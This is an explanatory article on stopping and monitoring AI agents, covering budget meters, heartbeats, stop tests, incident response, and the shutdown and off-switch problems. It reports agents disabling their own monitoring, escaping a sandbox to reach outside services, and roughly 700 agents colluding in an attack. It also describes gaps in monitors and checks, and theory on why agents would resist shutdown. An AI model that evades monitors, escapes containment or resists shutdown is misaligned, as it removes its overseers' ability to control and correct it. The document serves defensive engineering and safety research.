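An agent that repairs software often has permission to edit every file in a project. If the meter keeps its total or its settings in one of those files, the agent can change them without intending to escape control. It might delete old logs to free disk space, or drop the line that sets the ceiling while tidying a settings file. Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems* reports that agents weakened the monitoring OpenAI ran on them in two internal coding tasks in October 2026.

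The meter should run under a separate account, preferably on another machine, and the agent's program should only be able to send it new entries. A person should have to approve any change to the monitoring code, including changes made as part of a larger, apparently unrelated job. Operators should also look for missing entries, since an agent that has switched off its alerts leaves very few entries in the log.

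An agent has some influence over a monitor it can't edit, because the monitor reads text that the agent writes. OpenAI's monitoring relies on models' written reasoning. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that research at Anthropic and elsewhere has shown that such reasoning isn't always an accurate account of a model's goals. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had designed its training to minimise the chance that models learn to hide their intentions in their written reasoning. A monitor that also checks files, payments and network connections depends less on that training succeeding, and OpenAI's system also examines tool use.

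### Alerts that nobody turns into a stop

An OpenAI rule from August 2026 requires staff to pause an activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that an alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary is false. The monitoring system is meant to send the alert within 30 minutes of a concern coming up, so at most about an hour should pass between the first sign of trouble and the pause. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the rule covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as OpenAI's Sol, and all tool use by the more capable Astra.

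The procedure failed within five weeks. On 20 September 2026, an agent in a training run was trying to find information about a blog post's author and contacted a public chatbot for help with the clues, although its environment was supposed to have no live internet access. Teknófilo's Spanish-language report *Un agente de IA de OpenAI burló el aislamiento del entorno* gives the times from OpenAI's account. The fourth row of the table adds the deadline that the August rule would set.

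| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9:50 | The agent receives its first answer from outside |
| 10:02 | The monitor sends an alert of the highest priority |
| 10:05 | A member of staff acknowledges the alert |
| 10:32 | Thirty minutes have passed since the alert |
| 12:34 | Staff end the run by hand |

The monitor detected the problem in 12 minutes, and a person was looking at the alert three minutes later. OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, but it didn't, and staff took about two and a half hours to end it, as Stan (2026) also reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*. In the exposure formula, 152 of the 164 minutes fall between detection and the stop.

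According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), OpenAI's report attributes part of this to confusion. Because the run had not stopped by itself, people were unsure whether it should have been stopped at all. If staff know that dangerous runs stop automatically, they may assume that a run is safe because it is still going. An automatic stop that fails can therefore be worse than none, because without one, someone would have known that the decision was theirs.

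The August rule appears to apply, since this was a training run with tools on one of OpenAI's most capable models. If so, the deadline was about 10:32, and the run continued for two hours past it. The rule made a pause the default, but a person still had to order it, and nobody did.

A timer would fix this. The alert starts a 30-minute countdown, after which the system stops the run unless a named person has recorded why the alert is false. Acknowledging the alert shouldn't cancel the countdown, because it only means someone has seen the message. The timer could fail too, so a second program should check a few minutes later whether the run is still making model calls and, if it is, phone someone who can end it by hand.

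OpenAI's review found two more faults in the monitoring. A detector meant for this kind of network traffic did not cover the agent's environment, although the system was logging the traffic. The monitor had also rated some related alerts too low. When an outside service returned nothing useful, the monitor sometimes classified the agent's attempt to get out as a failure, even though its request had left the closed environment. Mediafax's Romanian report *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* adds that OpenAI found other cases in which agents had reached outside services in a similar way. A monitor that looks for leaks should rate alerts by what the agent sent out, regardless of what came back.

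The harm was small. After a test question worked, the agent sent the chatbot 18 more, and OpenAI called the incident "a lot less severe" than some earlier ones. But Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026) points out that it was the first such incident the company had reported since the August improvements. OpenAI stopped all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models while it looked for similar gaps. According to The Insider, training resumed on 1 October with the models disconnected from the internet. The failure had lasted two and a half hours and led to a pause of 11 days, counted from the incident. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI abandoned the training run and planned a new one.

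### Knight Capital

A similar failure at the American trading firm Knight Capital on 1 August 2012 cost the firm more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the failure in an October 2013 order against the firm.

When Knight installed new software on eight servers that sent orders to the stock exchanges, a technician missed one. That server still had old code that the firm had stopped using in 2003, and the new software reused the signal that had once switched that code on. The old code split a customer's order into smaller ones and originally sent them until a counter showed that the customer's order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether the old code still stopped. When the market opened on 1 August, the server began sending orders and didn't stop when the customers' orders were complete.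 In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades.

Knight's systems sent a group of staff 97 emails naming the error, starting about an hour and a half before trading began. The firm hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them on arrival. Anyone who had followed one up could have fixed the server before the market opened.

Once trading began, senior staff at Knight could see the unwanted shares piling up in one of the firm's accounts. That account had a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to the system that sent the orders. By the end, Knight had accidentally bought about $3.5 billion worth of some shares and sold about $3.15 billion worth of others. If these positions grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million in less than a second. The monitoring screen didn't show the limits, so whoever was watching had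 to know them already. The screen also fell behind when trading was heavy.

Staff also tried to repair the system while it was still trading. They removed the new software from the seven working servers, which made the old code start on those servers too. With a single command to halt all orders, they could have looked for the cause without losing more money.

The SEC already had a rule against this, Rule 15c3-5, which applies to brokers with direct access to an exchange. Before an order goes out, automatic controls must reject it if it would take the customer or the firm over a preset credit or capital limit, if its price or size is out of range, or if it appears to be a duplicate. The broker has to keep these controls under its own direct and exclusive control, with limited exceptions, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply. The SEC found that Knight had broken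 the rule, and the firm paid a $12 million penalty.

Most of this carries over to agents. Rejecting an order that *would* exceed the limit is the same idea as reserving money before a model call. The check for duplicates would catch many retry loops. The requirement that the broker control the checks corresponds to keeping the meter outside the agent's control. Knight's case also shows that having a limit isn't enough. The firm had a $2 million limit, so an auditor who asked only whether the account had one would have been satisfied.

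### A meter that dies silently

A spending meter that has crashed may keep showing its last reading. If that was $3.20 of a $20 budget, the agent will still appear to have $16.80 left a week later, however much it has spent.

The remedy is a heartbeat, a signal that the meter sends at regular intervals to the gateway or another component that can cut the agent off. If the signals stop, the gateway refuses the agent's calls. This is the dead man's switch described earlier, with the meter in place of the train driver. The agent's own program shouldn't be the only component checking for the signal, because a fault in that program could prevent it from detecting that the signals have stopped.

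Suppose a meter breaks down once a year on average and nobody notices until a monthly review. It will be down for about 15 days, so an agent that runs away at a random moment has a 4% chance of doing so while the meter is down. If the agent stops automatically after 30 seconds without a heartbeat signal from the meter, that chance falls to about one in a million.

The operator has to choose how many missing signals to tolerate. With a signal every ten seconds, there are 8,640 a day. If the network loses 1% of them at random and the gateway stops the agent after a single missing signal, there will be about 86 false stops a day, and someone will soon switch the heartbeat off. If the gateway waits for three missing signals in a row, a false stop happens about once every four months, but the agent can run unmetered for up to 30 seconds. Networks tend to lose several signals together, so false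 stops will be more frequent than this, and a week of real data will give a better setting than the calculation.

A heartbeat can continue after the meter has stopped measuring, because the part of the program that sends the signal may still work when the part that counts tokens has frozen, much as the driver's weight kept the pedal down at Waterfall. The signal should include something that only a working meter could produce, such as the time of the last call it counted. An even better check is for the operator to send the meter a small fake charge every minute, say one cent on a test account. If the account's total doesn't rise, the meter is broken.

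### Whether a broken meter should stop the agent

A heartbeat lets the operator detect that the meter has failed, but the operator also has to decide whether the agent should then stop (fail closed) or continue (fail open). Raj notes that OpenAI designed Control Room to keep working when other systems fail, which makes its fail-closed rule less disruptive. A small company's meter probably goes down more often than Control Room does.

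Suppose an agent does work worth $200 an hour and its meter is down for one hour a month. Failing closed, which stops the agent during that hour, costs $2,400 a year in lost work. Suppose also that the agent runs away once in 500 hours and that, without a ceiling, each runaway costs $5,000 before anyone notices. On these figures, failing open, which leaves the agent on, is far cheaper, with an expected loss of $10 for each hour the meter is down, or $120 a year.

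But that calculation assumes that meter failures and runaways are independent. A runaway agent makes many calls, and a high volume of calls is a likely cause of meter overload. Knight's screen fell behind for a similar reason. If one meter failure in ten happens during a runaway, failing open costs about $6,000 a year instead of $120. The break-even point in this example is one in 25. An operator can check how busy the agents were during past meter outages. Without such records, it is safer to assume a connection and fail closed.

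A false stop can also do harm that doesn't show up as lost work, as in the earlier examples of urgent calls from patients and half-moved records. Frequent false stops make staff distrust the mechanism, and staff may then raise the limits or add exceptions. The Oxford and SaferAI researchers describe this kind of drift, in which exceptions to permissions pile up through decisions that each seem sensible.

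Operators can reduce the harm without giving up the ceiling. A program can pause the run and keep its state, so that a false stop only delays the run until someone has checked it. An urgent service can pass its calls to human staff while the meter is down.

Another option is a small emergency allowance. If the shared meter stops responding, each agent may spend up to $2 more, tracked by its own program, before it has to stop. With 20 agents, an outage can cost at most $40, and short outages don't interrupt work. Each agent's count has to survive restarts, and the allowance needs a daily maximum, because otherwise agents would get another $2 each time the meter failed and recovered.

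The allowance limits only model spending, so relying on it isn't safe for an agent that can pay refunds. While the meter is down, that agent could keep answering questions but lose its access to payments. Operators often do best to choose separately for each type of action, for example by letting reading fail open and making anything irreversible fail closed.

### Checks that fail together

Any single check can fail, so the usual advice is to use several. OpenAI describes its safeguards as multiple layers that reduce dependence on any one of them. A second layer adds less protection if it fails for the same reasons as the first.

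Suppose a gateway and a provider's spending limit each fail once in every 100 times they are needed. If the failures are independent, both fail on the same occasion once in 100 × 100 = 10,000 times. But the two may share a cause. Perhaps they use the same outdated price list, or the same employee set up both and misread the same instruction. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. If *p* is the chance that one check fails and *b* the share of its failures that hit both at once, the chance that both fail is

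((1 − *b*) × *p*)² + *b* × *p*

The first part is the chance that two separate failures coincide, and the second is the chance of one shared failure. With *p* = 1% and *b* = 10%, the first part is 0.9% × 0.9% = 0.0081% and the second is 0.1%. The total is 0.1081%, or about once in 925 times. When a tenth of failures have a shared cause, the pair is almost eleven times as likely to fail as it would be if all failures were independent, and the shared part accounts for nearly all of the risk.

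| Arrangement | All checks fail together |
|---|---|
| Two independent checks | Once in 10,000 |
| A tenth of failures shared | Once in 925 |
| The same, with a third check that shares the same weakness | Once in 999 |
| Two checks, each twice as reliable, a tenth of failures shared | Once in 1,922 |
| Two checks, one in a hundred failures shared | Once in 5,050 |

The third check hardly helps because the shared fault disables it too. An operator with money for one improvement should usually remove a dependency that the existing checks share. For example, the gateway could calculate costs from a price list while the outer limit counts tokens, which requires no prices. The alert could go to a phone as well as to the company's chat system, in case the chat system is down. Estimating *b* is hard because few companies have enough failures on record to measure it, so 10% is only an example.

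The incident of 20 September involved at least three faults. The network restrictions had a gap, one detector didn't cover the environment, and the automatic stop didn't work. If these faults were independent and each happened once in 100 times, all three would coincide once in a million. It is much more likely that the individual faults were common, or that they shared a cause, such as an environment that nobody had fully connected to the safety systems, but one incident isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

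OpenAI responded by adding blocks at two independent layers, either of which would have prevented the access. This is the right kind of repair if the layers really are independent. Two blocks that rely on the same list of permitted destinations would both let through an address added to the list by mistake.

Monitors that run in sequence can miss more problems than the first one would alone. In OpenAI's monitoring, a first set of classifiers checks the model's internal activity and passes possible problems to other models, which review the reasoning and actions. This saves computing and filters out false alarms, but if the later stages review only what the first one flags, they can't catch what it misses. If the first stage flags 95% of real problems and the second confirms 95% of those, the system catches about 90%. To catch more, some of the later reviewers would also have to check a random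 sample of the sessions that the first stage cleared.

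## Testing a stop before relying on it

An operator can find most monitoring faults cheaply by causing them on purpose while the agent works on a harmless task. The tests need a separate account with the model provider and a small prepaid balance that doesn't refill automatically, because the ceiling may not work at all.

### The test programme

| Test | What the tester does | The stop passes if |
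|---|---|---|
| Each ceiling | Starts a harmless looping agent, with all other limits raised out of the way | The run ends at that limit, and the provider's record shows no spending above it |
| Many sub-agents | Starts 20 at once, with money left for two calls | At most two calls go through |
| Dead meter | Disconnects the meter while the agent is working | Calls fail within the planned time, and a person receives an alarm |
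| Bad prices | Deletes one price, halves another and feeds the meter old data | The unpriced model gets no calls, and another limit stops the other runs below the maximum acceptable loss |
| Restart | Kills and restarts the agent's program and the meter during a run | The recorded total never falls, and a stopped run stays stopped |
| Irreversible action | Pulls the switch during a simulated payment | The payment happens once or not at all, and the log marks any unknown result |
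| Outside check | Reads records that the agent can't write, after each of the other tests | They show activity before the stop and none after the permitted delay |

To test the looping agent, the tester can ask it to repair a program whose test always fails, and give it only two tools, one that runs the test and one that edits a scratch file. A real model may give up after a few attempts, so the tester also needs a scripted stand-in that answers every call with another tool request. Each limit needs its own run. If a limit of 50 steps always ends the run at $3, the $20 ceiling is never tested. Bhardwaj and colleagues found six limits in their own work that they had declared in a readable place but never enforced.

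The test needs a deadline, because a looping agent with a broken ceiling never finishes. Such a test is easy to mistake for one that hung because of a network problem. Bhardwaj and colleagues recommend recording a timeout as a separate result so that it isn't counted as a pass.

The sub-agent test must use a budget too small to cover all the calls, since a missing lock does no visible harm when the budget is large. The fault also depends on timing. If it appears in one attempt out of 20, a tester has a 21% chance of missing it in 30 attempts. Adding a one-second pause between the budget check and the reservation makes a missing lock show up almost every time, while a program with a proper lock only gets slower. If the company runs several copies of its gateway, the test should spread the sub-agents across all of them.

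The tester should try at least three ways of making the meter fail: switching it off, cutting its network connection, and freezing its counter while the heartbeat signal continues. Once the meter is back, its total should include any calls made while it was down.

In the test with a halved price, the $20 ceiling won't stop the run in time, so a token limit worth $25 at the true price should stop it at $25. The test isn't over until the daily comparison with the provider's bill also flags the wrong price.

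The worst time for a restart is after the program sends a call but before it records the charge. Suppose the agent has spent $12 of its $20 budget and has reserved 40 cents for that call. After the restart, the meter should count $12.40 as spent and allow at most $7.60 more. The tester should repeat this several times in one run, since a program that loses a little of the total at each restart may look fine after one.

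The payment test can run in the test environments that many banks and payment companies offer, where no real money moves. The tester pulls the switch at four moments: before the program records the payment, after it records the payment but before it sends it, while it waits for the bank's answer, and after the answer arrives but before the books are updated. Restarting the agent each time shows whether it pays twice. In *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, Tsipursky suggests adding work that is still waiting, such as a queued account update and an unsent message to a supplier. The tester withdraws the agent's permission halfway through, then checks that the queued actions and any tasks passed to other agents have also stopped.

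### Checking from outside

To confirm that an agent has stopped, the tester should check the provider's usage record, the network log, the cloud account's list of running machines and the logs of every system the agent can reach. The tester should also try the agent's old credentials to confirm that they no longer work.

Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* calls this a stand-down drill and argues that agents should have no access to systems until they have passed one. The drill also has to involve agents working as a team, because testing one agent at a time would not have revealed what happened in the July attack on Hugging Face. About 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

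The tester has to keep watching for longer than the slowest possible restart of the activity would take. Two minutes outlasts a permission cached for 30 seconds, but not a tool that runs for an hour or a job scheduled for midnight. A day of watching covers most agents. If a spending cap lifts at the start of the month, someone should check again then.

A system that stops its agents too readily could pass every test in the table. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore insist on two error rates, one for wrongly accepting bad work and one for wrongly rejecting good work. Running ordinary tasks under the same settings and counting how many the ceiling cuts short gives the equivalent of the second rate.

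### What a series of passes shows

Suppose a stop fails with probability *p* each time the operator needs it. The chance that it passes *n* independent trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean series, set this chance to 5% and solve for *p*:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 30 trials without a failure, the bound is 9.5%, and after 300 it is 1%. If the true failure rate were above the bound, a clean series of that length would happen less than one time in 20.

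For an agent that runs away 60 times a year, a failure rate of 9.5% would mean almost six runaways that the ceiling doesn't stop. At 1%, there would be fewer than one a year. An operator who could afford to lose $50 in a runaway might accept the 30 trials as enough, but one who could lose $50,000 should want many more.

Running 300 automatic tests at two minutes each takes ten hours. At one a week, drills that involve people take seven months to reach 30 and almost six years to reach 300. Operators will learn more from timing each of these drills than from counting the passes.

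After a failure, the count of passes restarts from zero, because the repaired program is a different version from the one that passed the earlier trials. The report to management should include every series of trials, since a team that repeats the series until one comes out clean can end up approving an unreliable stop. A stop that fails 5% of the time has a 21% chance of passing all 30 trials in a series, so a team that runs five series has about a 70% chance of getting at least one with no failures.

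The formula requires independent trials under the conditions in which the operator will use the stop. Like Khan's near-identical runs, 300 repetitions with a scripted model may amount to a single observation. And if all 300 trials take place on a quiet night, they don't show whether the stop works on a busy afternoon. Suppose the stop always fails under heavy load, which occurs 2% of the time. It could pass all 300 night-time trials, and the operator would believe the failure rate is below 1% when it is at least 2%. If runaway agents cause the load, the stop could fail almost every time it is needed.

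Splitting the trials among conditions helps, but it leaves less evidence for each condition. With 30 clean trials in each of ten conditions, the bound on the average failure rate is still 1% if real use is spread evenly over the ten, but the bound for any one condition is 9.5%. Operators should vary the model, the provider, the number of agents, the load and the length of the conversation, and run more trials where a failure would do the most harm. They should also test every environment in which agents run, because OpenAI's incident of 20 September took place in one that a detector didn't cover.

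Matthew Rogers, who works on industrial control systems at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), gives similar advice to operators of critical infrastructure. In MeriTalk's *CISA Preps CI Fortify Recovery Guidance, Urges Testing*, he warns that short, isolated tests can make a system look sound when nobody has tested the whole system. He also says operators can start small, for example by checking whether staff can reach each other by backup methods during an outage.

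### Checks that pass too easily

A test of a stop is only as reliable as the check that decides whether the stop has passed. Bhardwaj and colleagues' software contains a catalogue of 69 loops, each with its own check on the agent's work. They found 47 faulty checks in the catalogue, all in code that had already passed review and been released.

Bhardwaj and colleagues tested the repaired checks on correct, finished work that they had deliberately broken. They labeled a case "broken" based only on the change they had made, not on how the check responded. The program that made the changes was not allowed to read the checks, and an automatic test of its code enforced this. The repaired checks accepted none of the 209 broken cases. Using the Wilson interval, a standard formula, they put the upper bound on the false acceptance rate at 1.8%. The 3/*n* rule gives 1.4%.

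Bhardwaj and colleagues then left the checks unchanged and broke the work in new ways, and the checks accepted 23.3% of the broken cases. The earlier result looked so good because they had repaired the checks using the same collection of defects, until the checks could catch everything in it. A company that reruns the same seven tests after every repair will run into the same problem. Someone who didn't build the stop should invent new failures from time to time, without first reading how the checks work.

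The paper is a preprint whose authors tested their own system and wrote both the checks and the programs that produced the defects. They did not compare it with other agent software. The 23.3% therefore does not estimate how often another company's budget checks fail, but it is a good reason to distrust a perfect score on familiar tests. They have released the code and the broken cases, so others can repeat the measurement.

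All 47 faults were of one type, which the paper calls vacuity. A vacuous check passes when the thing it should examine is missing. In one loop, an agent had to repair accounts that didn't balance. The check confirmed that debits equalled credits and that every transaction had a category. An empty ledger meets both conditions, so an agent could have passed by deleting every transaction. The instructions prohibited deleting rows, but nothing checked for deletions.

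A budget check can have the same fault. Suppose a program looks each night for runs that cost more than $20 and reports success if it finds none. It will also report success if the meter crashed that morning and recorded no runs. The program should first confirm that records exist and that their number is roughly consistent with the provider's bill.

The check itself can also cause the missing data. Bhardwaj and colleagues' check for invented legal citations searched only for citations to law reports on its reference list. It never examined an invented case from an unlisted report, so the document passed. Similarly, a budget check that adds up the calls to every model on its price list would leave out calls to a new, unlisted model.

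In the other type of fault, self-attestation, the system being checked supplies the answer. For example, a program reads the agent's spending from the agent's own software and compares it with the ceiling. If the software has lost count and reports $3, the check passes. Confirming that the software returned a figure would help with a vacuous check, but it doesn't help with self-attestation. The program has to get the figure from a source the agent's software can't influence, such as the provider.

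Test equipment can cause this fault too. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested an installer on a simulated computer that accepted every installation. Many real computers rejected the installation, but the test kept passing. The scripted model in the ceiling test carries the same risk. If it always reports usage promptly and in full, a meter that can't handle missing reports will pass. The script should sometimes break the connection or leave out the token count, and some trials should use the real provider.

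Bhardwaj and colleagues had AI agents audit code that those agents hadn't written, and found three self-attested checks. Their collection of broken work could not have revealed these faults, because it contained only faults in the agents' output, and these were in the software that judged that output. Three cases don't show how common the fault is.

### Drills, evidence and recovery

On 16 October 2026, the US agencies CISA, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the National Security Agency (NSA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*, a guide to incidents in which AI agents get around their controls during training or testing. "Super intelligence" here means AI, because a recent executive order tells federal agencies to use that term, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident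 Response Practices*. The guide's ten practices are voluntary.

The agencies want operators to test their controls before using them, with both people and AI systems playing the attacker. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* notes that AI systems should play the attacker only where actions outside the test couldn't harm critical systems. The agencies also want operators to have shutdown policies for when a monitor breaks down or someone tampers with it, so any programme based on the guide should include the dead-meter test.

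The guide also calls for drills. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants in a NIST workshop in May recommended tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through an imagined incident. An exercise takes an hour or two and shows whether staff agree on who decides, whom to call and which agents to stop. It can't show whether the switch works, so operators also need technical drills. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that participants also warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react. A timed drill shows whether this is true of a particular agent.

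National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises what the agencies want operators to preserve after an incident. The list includes the model, its runtime environment, network logs, time-stamped records that an agent can't alter, and actions and tool calls that the controls rejected. A log of only successful calls would omit everything the agent tried after reaching its ceiling, which may be the best evidence of what it was doing. People should verify the key facts, and any AI model that helps should come from a different family than the one under investigation.

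A drill can test the saved records as well as the stop. Afterwards, someone who wasn't there uses the records to try to work out what the agent did, when the stop order came and when the agent took its last action. If they can't, the records would probably be inadequate after a real incident too.

Operators should restart agents from versions of the software and model that they have verified, after confirming that the monitors, logs, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms all work. They should also check that the improved controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. Feeding the recorded actions to the new controls is a more reliable test than running the agent again on the same task, because a model can behave differently the second time. A successful replay is still only one trial under one set of conditions. The agencies also want a written record of the decision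 to restart and of the remaining risk the organisation has accepted.

The guide is mainly for companies that train or evaluate advanced agents, although the agencies say it may also apply to companies that use them. An executive at the security firm Mitiga criticises this focus in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*. He points out that the guide lists the model, its surrounding software, the computer and the network as things to monitor, but leaves out the accounts and access tokens through which an agent acts. Mitiga sells security services, so it has an interest in finding gaps, but the omission matters for a stop test because an agent whose network traffic has ended may still have a valid token that another program can use.

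The guide's definition of an incident also excludes actions that an attacker caused, for instance through instructions hidden in a document. A company whose agents read email or web pages should test for such attacks anyway. Tsipursky proposes asking the agent to summarise a document that contains a malicious instruction. To test a ceiling, the instruction could tell the agent to keep searching for sources indefinitely. A good model will ignore the instruction, but the ceiling has to hold even if the model follows it.

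### What to ask before approving an agent

The person who approves a deployment may never see the code, but should get five answers in writing. The table gives invented answers for the agent that pays customer refunds, which now has daily limits of $500 on refunds and $60 on model calls.

| Question | Acceptable answer | Reason to withhold approval |
|---|---|---|
| What is the most we can lose? | $560 a day, counting refunds and model calls | The figure covers only model calls |
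| What is the longest stop delay? | 11 minutes, including 10 to detect the problem, measured in 30 drills | The figure covers only the switch |
| What happens if the meter fails? | Refunds stop within 30 seconds, and staff take over | Nobody has disconnected the meter to find out |
| When was the last full test? | 12 November 2026, with the current model, prices and permissions | Any of these has changed since |
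| Who may restart the agent? | The head of customer service or a named deputy | The software restarts it automatically |

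## Whether an AI system will let itself be stopped

Most of the failures described so far were accidents, such as a missing lock or a meter that lost its count. A more capable agent might also deliberately resist being stopped, and researchers have a simple argument for why.

### The shutdown problem

An agent sent to fetch coffee can't bring it if someone switches it off on the way. It therefore has a reason to avoid being switched off, even if nobody programmed it to protect itself. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell on this point: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The same reasoning applies to almost any goal.

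In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues asked how to design a system without this incentive. They call a system corrigible if it cooperates when people try to correct it, including when they change its goals or turn it off. A corrigible system also doesn't deceive its programmers. If its shutdown button breaks, it repairs the button or at least tells them. It also stays correctable as it changes itself or builds other systems.

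The shutdown problem is a smaller version of this, with a single button. The agent should do its job well until someone presses the button, and then shut down. It should neither prevent the press nor cause it, and any agents it builds should also shut down when someone presses the button.

Rewarding an agent for shutting down could keep it from resisting, but the size of the reward is hard to get right. Suppose finishing the task is worth 10 points to the agent, and there is a 50% chance that the programmers press the button first. If shutting down is worth 2 points, the agent averages 6 by leaving the button alone. If it would lose only 1 point for blocking the button, it could block it, finish the task and get 9. If shutting down is worth 15 points, the agent does best when the button is pressed, so it might misbehave on purpose to alarm the programmers into pressing it.

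Soares and colleagues then examined a method that adjusts the reward so that the agent expects the same amount whether or not anyone presses the button. The agent no longer has a reason to try to change the odds of a press, but it doesn't value a working button either. Suppose it writes the control software for heavy machinery. It wouldn't accept even a small delay to make the machinery obey the button, because it gains nothing by doing so. The adjustment makes up for whatever goes wrong in a shutdown.

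The adjustment can also give the agent a reason to press its own shutdown button. Suppose the agent will get 10 points if a coin lands heads and none if it lands tails, an average of 5. It could build an arm that presses the button on tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the agent would expect 10 points without a press, and the adjustment would credit it with the same 10 points after a press. Building the arm therefore raises the agent's expected score from 5 to 10.

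These results assume an agent that maximises the expected value of a score. Thornley proves three theorems that cover a wider class of agents. The first shows that an agent that can influence the button will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers the button unpressed, and will try to cause one if it prefers the button pressed.

This theorem needs six conditions, most of them modest. For example, the agent has to think at least one step ahead and prefer better chances of an outcome it likes. The easiest condition to question is that the agent has no objection to tampering with the button in itself. Developers could try to train an objection into it, but Thornley doubts they could be confident of success, because they can't yet predict or explain their systems' behaviour well enough.

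The second theorem suggests that a useful agent will often care whether the button is pressed. Suppose an agent's job is to discover facts, and a run can be short or long and yield from 0 to 5 facts, which gives 36 possible pairs of a short run and a long run. If the agent is indifferent between a short run with 3 facts and a long run with 4, it will prefer a short run with 4 facts to that same long run. Each long run can therefore tie with at most one short run, so at most 6 of the 36 pairs are ties. In the other 30 or more, the agent prefers one length to the other and so has a reason to influence the button.

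The third theorem concerns patience, which is the agent's willingness to give up something now for a larger gain later. Even a slightly patient agent will in some cases accept a worse result early on to control the shutdown button later, and a more patient agent will give up more. This is awkward for developers because long tasks require patience.

The last two theorems assume that the agent can rank any two outcomes. Thornley and others have therefore proposed training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses a test of this idea in a simple computer game, where agents collect coins and can press a button to make the game longer. Ordinary agents often learn to press the button, because a longer game lets them collect more coins. Agents trained this way chose at random between short and long games and played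 each almost as well as possible.

Thorstad objects that these agents collect fewer coins overall, and that the loss grows without limit as the longer game offers more coins. He considers this a large sacrifice for safety. But a company that worries about agents extending their own runs may gladly accept part of the loss, since it wants an agent that gains nothing from a longer run.

Thorstad also questions the argument behind the shutdown problem, at least as evidence that AI could cause human extinction or a similar catastrophe. An agent may have several goals, and if one of them is to respect people's wishes, avoiding shutdown works against that goal. A shutdown request also gives the agent information. Thorstad's dog would like to eat what it finds on a walk, but drops it when told to. An agent that receives an urgent request to stop learns that somebody thinks its work is dangerous.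 If the agent cares about harm, that may be reason enough to stop.

Other mathematical arguments for expecting resistance start from the goals an agent could have. One treats all goals that fit an agent's training as equally likely. Thorstad points out that, on this assumption, an agent that has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes might well steal an albino snake because none appeared in its training. Current models generalise much better than that. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) similarly objects to another well-known result, on the grounds that a fact about most possible goals is a poor guide to how one particular agent will behave.

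I find these objections convincing as a reply to anyone who thinks resistance is inevitable.

Thorstad's arguments are less comforting to an operator, because they concern whether an agent would resist being stopped when its actions would be catastrophic. An operator also has to stop agents that are making smaller mistakes, such as paying the wrong refunds, and the request to stop may not sound urgent.

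### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) expresses mathematically the idea that a shutdown gives the agent information. It describes a robot that tries to do what is best for a person but isn't sure what that is. The robot is considering an action. It can act at once and bypass the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

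Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Acting at once yields 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 on average, and switching off yields 0. If the robot defers to the person, and the person never errs, they will allow the good action and block the bad one, which yields 0.7 × 10 = 7 on average. The robot therefore does best by leaving the off switch working, because the person will use it only to prevent harm.

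Now suppose the person makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, blocking a good action or allowing a bad one. Deferring then yields

0.7 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.3 × 20 × *e* = 7 − 13*e*

This is more than 1 as long as *e* is below 6/13, or about 0.46, so the robot should defer even to someone who is wrong four times out of ten. The next table shows that it has much less reason to defer when it is more confident that the action is good.

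| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Acting at once | Deferring to an unerring person | Deferring is better if the person errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 46% of the time |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% of the time |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% of the time |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | Never better |

A robot that is certain about what it should do gains nothing by deferring to a person, and loses if the person ever makes a mistake. Sometimes a robot shouldn't defer, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. But a robot that is certain and wrong is dangerous, because it also has no reason to defer.

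The table simplifies by assuming that the person errs at a constant rate. In the paper's model, the person errs mainly when little is at stake, so when a mistake would be serious, deferring to the person is safer than the table indicates.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that too much uncertainty makes a robot less useful, especially if it has many actions to choose from. A designer therefore can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also describes a need for balance, because a very uncertain robot keeps asking and gets little done.

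The person's decision is also the robot's only source of information in the game. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs from them, and then decide for itself.

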